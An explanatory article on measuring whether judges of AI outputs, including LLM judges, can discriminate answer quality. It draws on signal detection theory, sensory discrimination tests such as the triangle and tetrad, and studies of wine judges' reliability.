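# Testing whether judges of AI outputs can tell differences in quality

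## What does it mean for a judge to discriminate quality?

A judge of AI outputs is a person or model that scores an AI system's answers or chooses between them. Developers depend on judges because much of what language models now write has no automatic test of quality. Relying on judges does not guarantee that they can tell a better answer from a worse one, but researchers can test whether they can.

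Suppose someone asks a chatbot to summarise a rental contract and gets two answers. They read equally well, but one gives the notice period as one month when it is actually three. A judge asked to choose the better summary in many such pairs picks the accurate one 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. A judge who spots the error in one pair out of five and guesses on the rest would get this score, because 20% plus half of the remaining 80% is 60%. So would a judge who has a faint impression of which summary is better in every pair, and is right 60% of the time.

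Some judges in use do little better than this. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 language models as judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 items with objectively correct verdicts. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, gave the correct verdict 64.5% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 96.4% of the time.

### Who judges, and what depends on it

Many human judges are crowd workers. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) paid theirs about £9.95 an hour to rate sentences for sentiment and toxicity. Other judges are experts, who cost more. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) puts the labour of checking five models' comments on student programs at 200 person-hours. Ordinary users also act as judges when they vote between two chatbots' answers on a public site such as Chatbot Arena.

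An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to judge AI outputs, together with its instructions and settings. Norman and colleagues count hundreds of documented deployments of LLM judges in industry. A reward model is similar. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes it as typically a language model modified to produce a single score instead of text.

A judge's verdicts can determine which model ranks first. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) considers systems in which a judge's score determines whether a response passes. In best-of-n selection, a system generates n answers to one prompt and keeps the one the judge rates highest. In training, a model learns to produce responses that the judge rates highly. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) gives a rough idea of how judges are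 used in one field. Of 49 studies, 37 used LLM judges only to evaluate, 9 made them part of a multi-agent system, and 3 trained models on their scores.

### Discrimination, reliability and agreement

Discrimination, or sensitivity, is the ability to respond differently to better and worse outputs because of their quality. It is easily confused with reliability, which is how consistently a judge repeats its own verdict on the same item. Norman and colleagues point out that a judge that always answers "A" would earn a perfect test-retest score without detecting any difference in quality. Qwen 3 8B behaved somewhat like this. Its test-retest reliability was above 0.95, yet when the researchers showed it each pair in both orders, the share of wins for the first position was 19 percentage points away from an even split.

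Agreement is the extent to which different judges give the same verdicts. Reliable judges can still disagree. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found judges that were reasonably consistent with themselves but disagreed substantially with one another. Agreement also does not show that judges can discriminate quality, because judges who all favour the longer answer will agree very well.

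A judge may also lean towards approving or rejecting responses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) works through the extreme case, in which a judge labels every response correct and the model under evaluation gets a perfect score whatever its true accuracy.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) measures both stability and discrimination by making small edits to scientific claims. Some edits changed only the wording or format, and should have left the verdict unchanged. Others made the claim stronger than its evidence supported, for instance by deleting a hedge, and should have changed the verdict. Seven LLM judges, held to a comparable level of stability, kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the harmful ones. The two rates have to be read together, because a judge that never changed its verdict would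 score 100% and 0%, and one that changed it after every edit would score 0% and 100%.

### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory, which psychologists adopted from engineering in the 1950s, is the standard way to separate how well a judge can tell good answers from bad ones from how readily it approves. Suppose the judge now sees one answer at a time and must approve or reject it. Each answer leaves an impression of quality, which the theory treats as a single number. Good answers leave higher impressions on average, but impressions vary within both the good and the bad answers, because sound answers can be clumsy, flawed ones can be fluent, and a human reader's attention wanders. Impressions vary even for an LLM judge that returns the same verdict on every rerun, because the answers themselves differ.

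The judge's impressions form two overlapping bell curves along a line, one for flawed answers and one further to the right for good answers. The judge sets a threshold, called the criterion, and approves any answer that falls above it. Approving a good answer is a hit, and approving a flawed one is a false alarm. (Some studies treat the flaw as the thing to detect, which reverses the sign of the criterion measure below but does not change the sensitivity measure.) Lowering the threshold increases both hits and false alarms. A judge can get more hits with fewer false alarms only if the curves overlap less.

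Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the two quantities that describe such a judge:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The hit rate is the share of the good curve above the threshold, so its z is the distance from the threshold up to the centre of that curve. The z of the false-alarm rate is the same distance for the flawed curve. Subtracting the second z from the first cancels the threshold and leaves d' ("d-prime"), the gap between the centres of the curves in units of the judge's noise. The other formula gives c, the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves, which is positive for a strict judge and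 negative for a lenient one. In Stanislaw and Todorov's example, the hit rate is 93.32% and the false-alarm rate is 30.85%. The z values are 1.5 and −0.5, so d' is 2 and c is −0.5, which means the judge is fairly sensitive and somewhat lenient.

The contract example was a forced-choice test, in which the judge must pick one of the samples. The judge picks whichever of the two seems better, so no approval threshold is involved. Sensory scientists use such tests on food and have tables that convert the percentage of correct answers to d'. *A Transfer of Technology from Engineering* (Wichchukit and O'Mahony, 2010) gives 76% correct for a d' of 1, 92% for 2 and 98% for 3. The judge who was right 60% of the time has a d' of about 0.36.

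If a judge is allowed to answer "tie", its score again depends on how large a difference it requires before stating a preference. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave an LLM judge 102 pairs of identical answers, and it correctly declared no preference on all of them under both a neutral prompt and a strict one. The strict prompt therefore had no false preferences to remove, but on 102 pairs with a known better answer it reduced the judge's correct choices from 82.4% to 58.8%.

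The arithmetic assumes that both curves are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov note that this assumption cannot be tested with approve-or-reject data. It may well be false for language models. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, looked at how well three models' confidence separated their own right answers from their wrong ones, and found unequal widths in all 42 conditions. When the widths differ, d' changes with the threshold, so small differences in d' between a very strict judge and a very lenient one deserve little weight.

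### Two judges with the same accuracy

Ana and Ben each review 100 good answers and 100 flawed ones. The figures are invented.

| | Good answers approved | Flawed answers approved | Verdicts correct | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 65 | 35 | 65% | 0.77 | 0 |
| Ben | 31 | 1 | 65% | 1.83 | 1.41 |

Ana and Ben have the same accuracy, but Ben is far better at telling good answers from flawed ones. He loses most of that advantage because his threshold for approving an answer is too high. If he lowered it to the midpoint between his two curves, he would be right 82% of the time. A clearer instruction might get him to lower it, or he could give graded scores and let someone else set the pass mark.

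Ana's threshold is already at the midpoint, and with equal numbers of good and flawed answers, no other threshold would make her more accurate. If she were strict enough to pass only 10 of the flawed answers, she would pass only about 30 of the good ones, and her accuracy would fall to 60%. She needs better evidence, such as the contract alongside the summary, or more time or knowledge. If she can't get these, someone else should judge the answers. In a forced-choice test, Ana would have been right on about 71% of pairs and Ben on about 90%, which would have shown the difference between them immediately.

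Stanislaw and Todorov describe factory inspectors who catch fewer faulty items later in a shift. This usually happens because their threshold for calling an item faulty drifts, and remedies for that drift would not help an inspector who could no longer see the faults.

LLM judges show both patterns. Jain and colleagues had 14 models check feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty student programs. The judges typically approved over 96% of the valid comments and rejected under 25% of the invalid ones. A judge with exactly those two rates would have a d' of about 1.1 and a c of −1.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro was stricter than the others but no better at telling valid comments from invalid ones. It rejected 53.5% of invalid comments but approved only 83.8% of valid ones, which also gives a d' of about 1.1.

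The judge in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which graded a model's answers to legal questions, discriminated much better. Measured against human annotators, it approved 85% of the correct answers and about 3% of the incorrect ones, which gives a d' of roughly 2.9 and a c of 0.4. It agreed with the annotators 88% of the time. The lenient judge of programming feedback would be right about 91% of the time, because only about 7.5% of that feedback was invalid, and approving every comment would score 92.5%. Accuracy therefore ranks the lenient judge higher, even though it is worse at telling good items from bad. Some of the gap in d' may come from the items, because d' depends on both the judge and the items, and legal errors could be easier to see than bad programming advice.

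Leniency can be the right choice. The best threshold depends on how common flawed answers are and how harmful each kind of error is. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* illustrates this with airport baggage screeners, for whom bombs are very rare and missing one is disastrous. No threshold makes a judge with a d' of 1.1 good at finding bad comments. If 7.5% of comments are invalid and both errors are equally harmful, the judge does best by approving nearly all comments. The midpoint is the best threshold only when approving a bad comment is about 12 times as harmful as rejecting a good one.

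The wording of the prompt also shifts judges' thresholds. Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave 60 judge set-ups the correct answers to hard exam questions and had them mark responses. Average accuracy was 96.5% and barely changed with the prompt. But wrongly accepted answers made up 81.3% of errors under a bare prompt and 52.4% under a long, detailed one. *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests models on human rights, likewise found that adding examples to the judges' prompts shifted their thresholds without uniformly improving their agreement with people.

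### Where the standard comes from

To calculate any of the hit rates above, someone must already know which answers are good. If that knowledge comes from the judge being tested, or from others with the same blind spots, the test is circular. Researchers therefore look for gold labels, which are verdicts they can treat as correct on the basis of construction, proof or independent checking.

One way to test whether a judge can discriminate quality is to give it answers constructed to differ in quality. Zhu assembled short science answers from checklists of claims, leaving some out and often substituting similar-sounding sentences, so that each answer's true score was known in advance. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted 10.4% of the absent claims and rejected 0.1% of the present ones, so it was sensitive to the difference and lenient when it erred. But this method tests only whether a judge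 detects the constructed flaw, which may be much more obvious than the flaws models produce unprompted. On an earlier version of Zhu's set, judges from the same model family tracked the true scores almost perfectly, leaving no errors to study. Constructing the difference also doesn't always establish which version is better, and Chen and colleagues still needed human annotators to confirm this for their edits.

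Other tests use questions with checkable answers, such as arithmetic, code that must pass tests, or short facts. These leave out most of what people mean by quality in an essay or advice, and a correct answer can still be badly explained. The checking can also be wrong. Cacioli's program compared answers with lists of accepted ones, and a human spot-check found it missed 30.1% of the correct answers, mostly because the lists were incomplete or the model's answers were wordy.

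For everything else, the standard is the consensus of experts, or of whatever people the budget allows. Experts can share a mistake, and Usami and colleagues note that some pairs have more than one defensible rating, so a dissenting judge is not necessarily wrong. Human votes may also follow something other than quality. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors that used only the surface form of answers, and these reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public test sets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot comparisons. A judge could match many of those votes without considering content. Where human labels run short, judges may even be tested against their own verdicts. Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict of their 60 judges as correct wherever at least 90% of them agreed, and they acknowledge that this weakens their findings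 on accuracy.

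## How do sensory scientists test whether a taster can tell two samples apart?

Food companies often change an ingredient or supplier and hope customers won't notice. To check, they ask people to tell the old version from the new one. Linander (2018), in *Analyzing Product and Individual Differences in Sensory Discrimination Testing*, notes that such tests are for products that differ only subtly, since large differences are obvious without a test.

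Suppose a drinks company reduces the sugar in its lemonade. A tester pours the original and the new recipe into identical cups marked with random codes. The next step depends on the format of the test.

### The main formats

| Format | What the taster gets | Question | Chance of guessing right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired comparison (2-AFC) | One cup of each recipe | Which is sweeter? | 1/2 |
| Three-alternative forced choice (3-AFC) | One cup of the original and two of the new recipe | Which is sweetest? | 1/3 |
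| Duo-trio | A reference cup, then one cup of each recipe | Which matches the reference? | 1/2 |
| Triangle | Two cups of one recipe and one of the other | Which is the odd one out? | 1/3 |
| Tetrad | Two cups of each recipe | Which cups belong together? | 1/3 |
| Same-different | Two cups, sometimes of the same recipe | Are they the same or different? | Not fixed |
| A-not-A | One cup at a time, after learning how the original tastes | Is this the original? | Not fixed |

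The guess rate is the number of right answers divided by the number of possible answers. In the tetrad, for example, four cups can be sorted into two pairs in three ways, and one of them is right, so the guess rate is one in three.

Paired comparison and 3-AFC require the tester to know how the samples differ. If the new lemonade is just as sweet but has a bitter aftertaste, a question about sweetness may miss the change. In the duo-trio, triangle and tetrad tests, tasters can use any difference they notice, but a correct answer reveals less. According to standards body ASTM's duo-trio standard (2018), the test does not determine the size or direction of a difference or identify the attribute responsible, and it is statistically less efficient than the triangle but easier for tasters. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) also has standards for paired comparison (ISO 5495),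 the triangle (ISO 4120), the duo-trio (ISO 10399) and A-not-A (ISO 8588).

Testers vary the order of the samples because position affects the answers. *Three-stimulus procedures in olfactory psychophysics* (Frijters, 1980) describes a smell experiment that included sets of three paper strips all carrying the same solution. When asked for the strongest, people chose the first strip 46 times out of 108 and the last 22 times. Frijters attributes this to adaptation, meaning that the nose loses sensitivity with each sniff.

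Same-different and A-not-A tests have no fixed guess rate because a taster can favour one answer. In a same-different test, the tester therefore has to include both identical and different pairs and record the results for each kind separately.

A taster in a same-different test also has to decide how far apart two impressions must be before they count as different. Wichchukit and O'Mahony call this criterion τ (tau) and compare it to a yardstick whose length varies between tasters and over time. Two tasters can both have a d' of 1 but use different criteria. If one says "different" whenever two impressions are at least 1 unit of noise apart, that taster will say it for 58% of the different pairs and 48% of the identical ones. If the other requires a gap of at least 2 units, the figures fall to 26% and 16%. A tester who looked only at the different pairs would think the first taster was much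 more sensitive, though the two are equally sensitive.

In an A-not-A test, the taster instead needs a dividing line between "original" and "not original", much like the approval threshold of a judge who sees one answer at a time. The tester can calculate d' from hits and false alarms in the same way. In one of Wichchukit and O'Mahony's examples, a taster with 68% hits and 30% false alarms has a d' of about 1.

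For same-different tests, the calculation also depends on how the taster decides. Some tasters may judge how different the two samples taste, while others may classify each sample separately and compare the labels. Wichchukit and O'Mahony suggest checking which strategy a taster uses by making the taster stricter or more lenient and plotting hits against false alarms at each level of strictness. The shape of the resulting ROC curve can indicate the strategy.

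### Turning a percentage into d'

A score of 60% is modest in a paired comparison, where guessing gives 50%, but good in a triangle test, where guessing gives 33%. Allowing for the guess rate doesn't make scores fully comparable, because some formats are harder than others. Sensory scientists put scores from different formats on one scale using a model that the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone published in 1927. Food scientists usually call this Thurstonian modelling, and it makes the same assumptions as the simplest version of signal detection theory (two equally wide normal curves, with centres d' apart).

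Here the curves describe how sweet each recipe seems from one sip to the next. Wichchukit and O'Mahony list reasons why the same recipe can seem different, including changes in saliva, adaptation, fading memories of earlier samples, and unevenness in the food.

The model also needs a decision rule for each format. In a paired comparison, the taster picks the cup that left the sweeter impression. The difference between the two impressions has an average of d' and a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of the two impressions add up. The taster is right whenever this difference is above zero, so the probability of a correct answer is

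Pc = Φ(d'/√2)

where Φ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a given value. When d' is 1, Pc is Φ(0.707), or 76%. In 3-AFC the original has to leave a sweeter impression than both of the other cups, which happens 63% of the time.

In a triangle test, the taster has to find the odd cup without knowing whether it is the sweeter or the less sweet one. The standard model assumes that the taster takes the two most similar impressions to be from the same recipe and names the remaining cup. This gives the right answer only if the two matching cups seem closer to each other than either does to the odd one. Put another way, the odd cup's impression must be further from the midpoint of the other two than 1.5 times the gap between them. Christensen, in *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR*, gives the resulting formula:

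Pc = 2 ∫₀^∞ {Φ[−z√3 + d'√(2/3)] + Φ[−z√3 − d'√(2/3)]} φ(z) dz

Here z is the gap between the matching cups, divided by √2, and φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z. The two terms in the braces are the chances that the odd cup is far enough away on the sweeter side and on the less sweet side. The integral averages over all possible gaps. At a d' of 1, the taster has only a 42% chance of picking the odd cup.

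A tester can invert these formulas to convert a percentage from any test format into d'. A standard from ASTM (2003) gives procedures for this, so a company can compare panels that took different tests. The standard applies to a single sensory attribute and assumes equal variance. The single-attribute condition is awkward for triangle tests, because people often choose them when they don't know which attributes have changed.

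### The paradox of the discriminatory non-discriminators

An older way of correcting for guessing assumes that a taster either detects the difference and answers correctly, or detects nothing and guesses. If pg is the guess rate and pd is the proportion of "discriminators", then

Pc = pg + pd(1 − pg)

This reasoning gives a score of 60% for the judge who spots the error in one pair out of five and guesses on the rest. Christensen considers it almost always unreasonable to divide tasters into those who always detect a difference and those who always guess.

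It also leads to a paradox, which Gridgeman described in 1970. As Linander recounts it, some tasters who failed to find the odd sample in a triangle test, and so counted as non-discriminators, answered correctly in a paired comparison of the same two products.

Frijters resolved the paradox in 1979 by working out what each task requires. He showed that 3-AFC is easier than the triangle because the taster already knows whether the target is more or less intense than the others, as Schifferstein (2022) explains in *Jan E.R. Frijters (1947–2022)*. Suppose the two cups of new lemonade leave sweetness impressions of 3 and 5, and the original leaves an impression of 6. A taster asked for the sweetest cup picks the original and is right. If asked for the odd one out, the same taster picks the cup at 3, because 5 and 6 are closest, and is wrong. If the two new cups instead leave impressions of 5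 and 6 and the original leaves a 2, the taster is right only when asked for the odd one out. This is less common because the original usually tastes sweeter.

For the same tasters and lemonade, at a d' of 1, the older formula would give a proportion of discriminators of 52% in a paired comparison, 45% in a 3-AFC test and 13% in a triangle test.

Frijters tested his explanation in the 1980 smell experiment. Eighteen employees of a poultry research institute sniffed sets of three strips dipped in a fragrance compound, with one strip stronger or weaker than the other two. On separate occasions, he asked them to find the odd strip, the strongest strip or the weakest strip. At the highest concentration, the two groups of nine found the odd strip 59% and 56% of the time. The combined group found the strongest strip 78% of the time and the weakest 72% of the time. The older formula gives 39% and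 33% discriminators when the question is which strip is odd, but 67% and 58% when it is which strip is strongest or weakest.

At that concentration, d' was 1.94 and 1.75 when people looked for the odd strip, 1.55 when they looked for the strongest and 1.32 when they looked for the weakest. Each value is based on only 54 answers, and at the lowest concentration the question about the weakest strip gave the highest value. Frijters therefore compared how quickly d' rose with concentration across the whole range. The average slope was 3.90 for the odd strip and 3.56 for the strongest or weakest, a difference that was not statistically significant.

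In a similar puzzle, people gave more consistent answers about which sample they preferred than about which was odd. Some researchers concluded that people are more sensitive to differences when judging what they like. *Preference gives more consistent judgments than oddity* describes a new experiment in which some preference questions had the same decision structure as the search for an odd sample. People did no better on those questions than when they looked for the odd sample, so the decision rule explains the earlier results without any difference in sensitivity.

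### What each format costs

The difficulty of a format determines how many trials the tester needs. The usual measure is statistical power, the probability that a test detects a difference that exists. With p₀ as the guess rate and p₁ as the success rate at the d' of interest, the number of trials for 80% power at a one-sided 5% significance level is approximately

n = {[1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))] / (p₁ − p₀)}²

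For a paired comparison at a d' of 1, p₀ is 0.5 and p₁ is 0.760. The numerator is 1.18 and the denominator is 0.26, so n is about 21. For a triangle test, p₀ is 0.333 and p₁ is 0.418. The numerator is almost the same, at 1.19, but the denominator is only 0.085, so n rises to 198.

| Format | Correct at d' = 1 | Trials for 80% power | Cups to taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-AFC | 63% | 16 | 48 |
| Paired comparison | 76% | 21 | 42 |
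| Tetrad | 49% | 56 | 224 |
| Triangle | 42% | 198 | 594 |
| Duo-trio | 58% | 226 | 678 |

These trial counts are approximate. For a triangle test at a d' of 0.9, the formula gives 291 trials, which matches Christensen's figure, but his exact calculation gives 297. At a d' of 1, exact calculations give 23 trials instead of 21 for the paired comparison and about 202 instead of 198 for the triangle. Adding trials can also lower power, because the number of correct answers needed for significance rises in whole steps. In Christensen's example, 297 triangles give 80.2% power but 300 give only 77.4%.

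The ranking agrees with published power calculations. With 20 trials and a d' of 1.5, Linander reports power of 99% for 3-AFC, 94% for paired comparison, 86% for the tetrad, 43% for the triangle and 29% for the duo-trio.

The gap between the two tests widens as the difference between the samples gets smaller. Near zero, success in a paired comparison rises in proportion to d', but success in a triangle test rises in proportion to its square. At a d' of 0.5, a paired comparison needs about 79 trials and a triangle test about 2,740. A tester who knows which attribute to ask about can therefore save many trials by using a paired comparison.

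When the nature of the difference is unknown, the tetrad requires the smallest experiment of these formats. In an article from ASTM (2016), Ennis writes that a tetrad experiment may be one third to one half the size that other existing methods need. However, a fourth sample tires tasters more and gives them more to remember, which could reduce d'. Garcia and Ennis (2012) measured such a reduction in *A large-scale experimental comparison of the tetrad and triangle tests in children*, but the tetrad was still more powerful than the triangle test.

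The triangle and tetrad have the same guess rate, so they have the same power whenever tasters get the same percentage right. In one of Linander's examples, tasters get 42% right in a tetrad when d' is 0.71, but in a triangle they need a d' of 1 to do as well. The fourth sample would therefore have to reduce d' by about 30% before the tetrad no longer needed fewer trials than the triangle.

### Showing that two samples are similar

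A company that has changed its recipe usually hopes that tasters can't tell the new version from the old. But tasters may fail to show a real difference because the test had too few trials. In a test with 30 triangles, they need 15 correct answers for a significant result. If d' is 1, such a test will detect the difference only about 23% of the time.

Frijters's comparison of slopes has the same weakness. The slopes of 3.90 and 3.56 had standard errors of 0.26 and 0.21, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.35 to 1.03. His data fit the theory that d' is the same for both tasks and are strong evidence against the older formula, but they don't rule out a moderate difference in d'.

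A similarity test reverses the burden of proof. The tester first sets a limit, the smallest difference that would matter, and assumes that the true difference is at least that large unless tasters give too few correct answers for this to be plausible. The p-value is the probability of that few correct answers or fewer if d' were exactly at the limit.

In one of Linander's examples, tasters get 28 of 60 tetrads (47%) right, and the tester has set 1.3 as the smallest d' that would matter. The similarity test gives a p-value of 0.048, so the tester can conclude that d' is below 1.3. An ordinary difference test on the same answers is also significant. The two results are compatible because tasters can detect the difference, but it is smaller than the tester's limit.

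Similarity tests can need many trials. Linander calculates that a tester needs 81 tetrads for a 90% chance of showing that d' is below 1 if there is no true difference, and 160 if the true d' is 0.5.

A claim that two samples are similar means little without the limit, the largest d' that still counts as similar. *Thurstonian Scaling for Sensory Discrimination Methods* (2025) describes a d' between 0.5 and 1 as a slight difference that not every taster will consistently detect, and one between 1 and 2 as a moderate difference that many are likely to detect. Yet its worked example uses a limit of 3 and finds the samples significantly similar. At a d' of 3, tasters would get 98% of paired comparisons right, so few companies would call the samples interchangeable.

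Some standards use a shortcut: the tester runs a high-power difference test and claims similarity if the result is not significant. Linander accepts this when the tester keeps to the planned number of trials, but shows how it fails otherwise. For a plan of 49 tetrads and a limit of 1, both the shortcut and a proper similarity test declare similarity at 19 or fewer correct answers. If the tester runs 100 tetrads instead, the shortcut requires 37 or fewer, while the proper test allows up to 42. The shortcut makes similarity harder to claim as the tester collects more data, because a large enough difference test will detect even trivial differences.

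### Finding a few able tasters in a weak panel

Christensen points out that these similarity tests concern the population on average. A low average could mean that everyone on the panel has a faint impression of the difference, or that two people detect it easily and the rest can't detect it at all. One answer per taster isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so each taster has to repeat the test.

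Linander analyses an example in which 15 tasters each complete 12 tetrads. Guessing would give an average of 4 correct answers. The scores are 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 6, 10 and 11. Together the tasters get 70 of 180 right, or 39%, and a test on the pooled answers gives a p-value of 0.068, which is not significant. But two tasters do much better than the pooled result suggests. Someone guessing would get 10 or more right only about once in 1,800 attempts. The other 13 tasters get 49 of 156 right, or 31%, which is slightly below chance.

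An ordinary binomial model assumes that every taster has the same probability of answering correctly. The beta-binomial model lets this probability vary between tasters, drawing each one's from a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. Fitting the model gives estimates of the average probability and how widely tasters vary around it. A corrected version keeps every taster's probability at or above the guess rate, since a taster who detects nothing still guesses right a third of the time in a tetrad.

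The corrected model gives strong evidence that the 15 tasters differ in ability (p = 0.0003). A joint test of whether any of them can detect a difference gives p = 0.0004, compared with 0.068 from the pooled answers. The average d' is 0.61, but few of the tasters have a d' close to that.

The method is less dependable than these p-values suggest. The 90% confidence interval for the average d' runs from 0 to 0.92, so it includes zero even though the joint test is highly significant. Linander attributes this to formulas that are accurate only for large samples, and mentions unpublished studies of panels with 20 tasters and two trials each, in which a test meant to have a 5% false-positive rate had one of about 1%. The model also describes the panel as a whole, so it doesn't establish that any particular taster can tell the samples apart. The two best scorers stand out only once the results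 are known, so a tester who wants to hire them should retest them with fresh samples. ISO 8586 covers the selection and training of assessors.

Low scores need similar caution. A single taster needs 8 correct answers out of 12 tetrads to beat chance at the 5% level, and someone with a d' of 1 would do so only about 18% of the time. Some of the 13 apparent guessers may therefore have useful sensitivity that 12 tetrads didn't detect. If the tester knows which attribute differs, 23 paired comparisons per person would detect a d' of 1 more than 80% of the time.

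## How reliable are expert tasters, and how far do price and labels sway them?

Wine judges score a product that has no agreed measure of quality, and their scores influence what people buy. Competitions seldom check whether a judge would give the same wine the same score twice. *Wine stars and bars* notes that it is extremely rare for the same wine to be secretly served twice within a flight (a set of wines tasted in one session), so each judge usually scores each wine only once.

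In *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, Hodgson (2008) tested 65 to 70 expert judges a year between 2005 and 2008. Each panel of four tasted a flight of 30 wines that included sets of three glasses poured from the same bottle. About 10% of the judges kept their scores for the same wine within a single medal group, such as silver. Another 10% sometimes gave one glass a bronze and another glass from the same bottle a gold.

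The errors look smaller when measured in points. In *Is Wine Fake?*, an essay reviewing research on wine expertise, the psychiatrist and writer Scott Alexander (2022) puts the average gap between two scores that one of Hodgson's judges gave the same wine at about four points, where most wines get between 80 and 100. If scores follow a normal curve, this implies a standard deviation of about 3.5. *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings* (Bodington, 2023) describes an international scale on which bronze starts at 80, silver at 85 and gold at 90. A wine with a long-run average of 87.5 is in the middle of the silver band. A judge whose scores vary this much would give it a silver 52% of the time, and three silvers in a row only 14% of the time. Most judges with moderate noise would therefore fail Hodgson's test, and some who passed may have been lucky.

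Hodgson's judges were more consistent about the wines they disliked than the ones they liked. Signal detection theory would predict this, because a faulty wine differs more from the wines around it than one sound Chardonnay does from another. The medal groups may also contribute, because scores below the bronze threshold can vary widely and still all mean no medal.

Hodgson also used analysis of variance to divide the variation in each panel's scores into parts. One part comes from some wines getting higher scores from everyone, another from some judges being more generous, and a third, called the interaction, from particular judges favouring particular wines. The rest is the scatter in one judge's scores for the same wine, which only repeated samples can reveal. The analysis tests whether each of the other parts is larger than this scatter would produce by chance. Hodgson concluded that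 only about half of the panels gave awards based solely on wine quality. The other panels' awards weren't necessarily random, because the wines can matter even when the identity of the judges matters too.

Results also vary between competitions. Alexander describes a later study in which Hodgson looked at wines entered in three or more competitions. Of the wines that won gold in at least one, 84% received no award in at least one other. This figure depends a lot on how many competitions each wine enters. A wine with a 45% chance of receiving no award at each of three further competitions would have an 83% chance of receiving none in at least one of them.

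### The same judge with closer wines

Ashton (2012), in *Reliability and consensus of experienced wine judges*, reviewed earlier studies and found an average correlation of about 0.5 between a wine judge's repeated scores, lower than in the other professions he compared.

A correlation of 0.5 means that half of the variance in a judge's scores comes from lasting differences in how that judge sees the wines, and half is noise. Two wines that are one standard deviation apart in the judge's long-run opinion are then also one standard deviation of noise apart, which is a d' of 1. The judge would rank them in line with that long-run opinion 76% of the time.

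The correlation depends on the wines as well as the judge. If a judge with a correlation of 0.5 moved to a competition where the wines were half as varied, the noise would stay the same, but the variance due to the wines would fall to a quarter, and the correlation would fall to 0.2. With wines twice as varied, it would rise to 0.8. Competition entries are probably more alike than wines in general, because producers have little reason to enter their poor wines. Ashton's comparison has the same problem, since doctors, for example, may see patients who differ more from one another than competition wines do.

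Inconsistency on closely matched entries is therefore weak evidence that a judge lacks expertise, but much stronger evidence that the medals are unreliable. If a judge's repeated scores correlate at 0.2, a single score can't correlate above about 0.45 (√0.2) with any true measure of quality. A shopper choosing between that judge's gold and silver winners learns little from the medals, even if the judge could easily identify the grapes in both wines.

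### Bias, discrimination and variation

Cao and Stokes (2010), in *Evaluation of Wine Judge Performance through Three Characteristics*, assessed judges at a US wine competition on bias, discrimination and variation. They used these characteristics to identify judges with unusual scoring patterns and explain why those judges disagreed with the others, which could help organisers select and train judges.

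A simple model shows how the three characteristics fit together:

score = a + b × quality + noise

Here a is the judge's bias, or how generously the judge scores overall. The slope b is discrimination, or how much the judge's average score rises per unit of quality. Variation, s, is the standard deviation of the noise. If two wines differ in quality by D, the judge's d' for that pair is bD/s.

Suppose three judges score two wines many times, and wine Y is better than wine X. The figures are invented.

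| Judge | Average score for X | Average score for Y | Standard deviation of repeated scores | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 90 | 95 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Dev | 86 | 87 | 1 | 1 |
| Elin | 84 | 89 | 5 | 1 |

Carla is the most generous and the best at telling the wines apart. An organiser could correct her bias by subtracting a constant. Dev repeats his scores most closely, but he barely separates the wines. Elin gives them averages five points apart, but her scores for the same wine vary widely. Dev and Elin have the same d', and if the organiser multiplied Dev's scores by five, they would have the same gap and spread as Elin's. So neither a steep slope nor a small spread proves that a judge is sensitive.

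### The case for expertise

Gawel and Godden (2008), in *Evaluation of the consistency of wine quality assessments from expert wine tasters*, found tasters more consistent than Hodgson did. Over 15 years they collected scores from 571 people on an advanced course at the Australian Wine Research Institute, three quarters of them winemakers. The tasters scored each wine's overall quality out of 20. They knew the researchers were checking their performance, but not which wines in each large set were duplicates.

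Gawel and Godden found that about two thirds of the tasters showed statistically significant reliability with red wines, and about half did with whites. Most of the consistent tasters also gave different wines widely different scores, so their consistency did not come from giving every wine a similar score. Gawel and Godden found no systematic change in performance over the 15 years.

Tasters may have done better with reds partly because of colour, which Gawel and Godden suggest they used as a sign of quality. This is sensible, because deep colour tends to accompany strong flavour in red wine. But a taster who relied on colour could score duplicates consistently without detecting anything by taste or smell.

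*Rate the Raters* (Bodington, 2020) used correlations to assess 54 judges who had rated 2,811 wines at a commercial competition. Most judges' ratings had a strong positive correlation with those of others, but about 10% of the judges, or roughly five people, gave ratings indistinguishable from random ones. This method can't distinguish a judge who guesses from one who has stable but unusual preferences, since neither will match the other judges.

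Averaging several judges' scores reduces the noise. If the scores of any two judges correlate at r, the average of k judges should correlate with the average of another k similar judges at

kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

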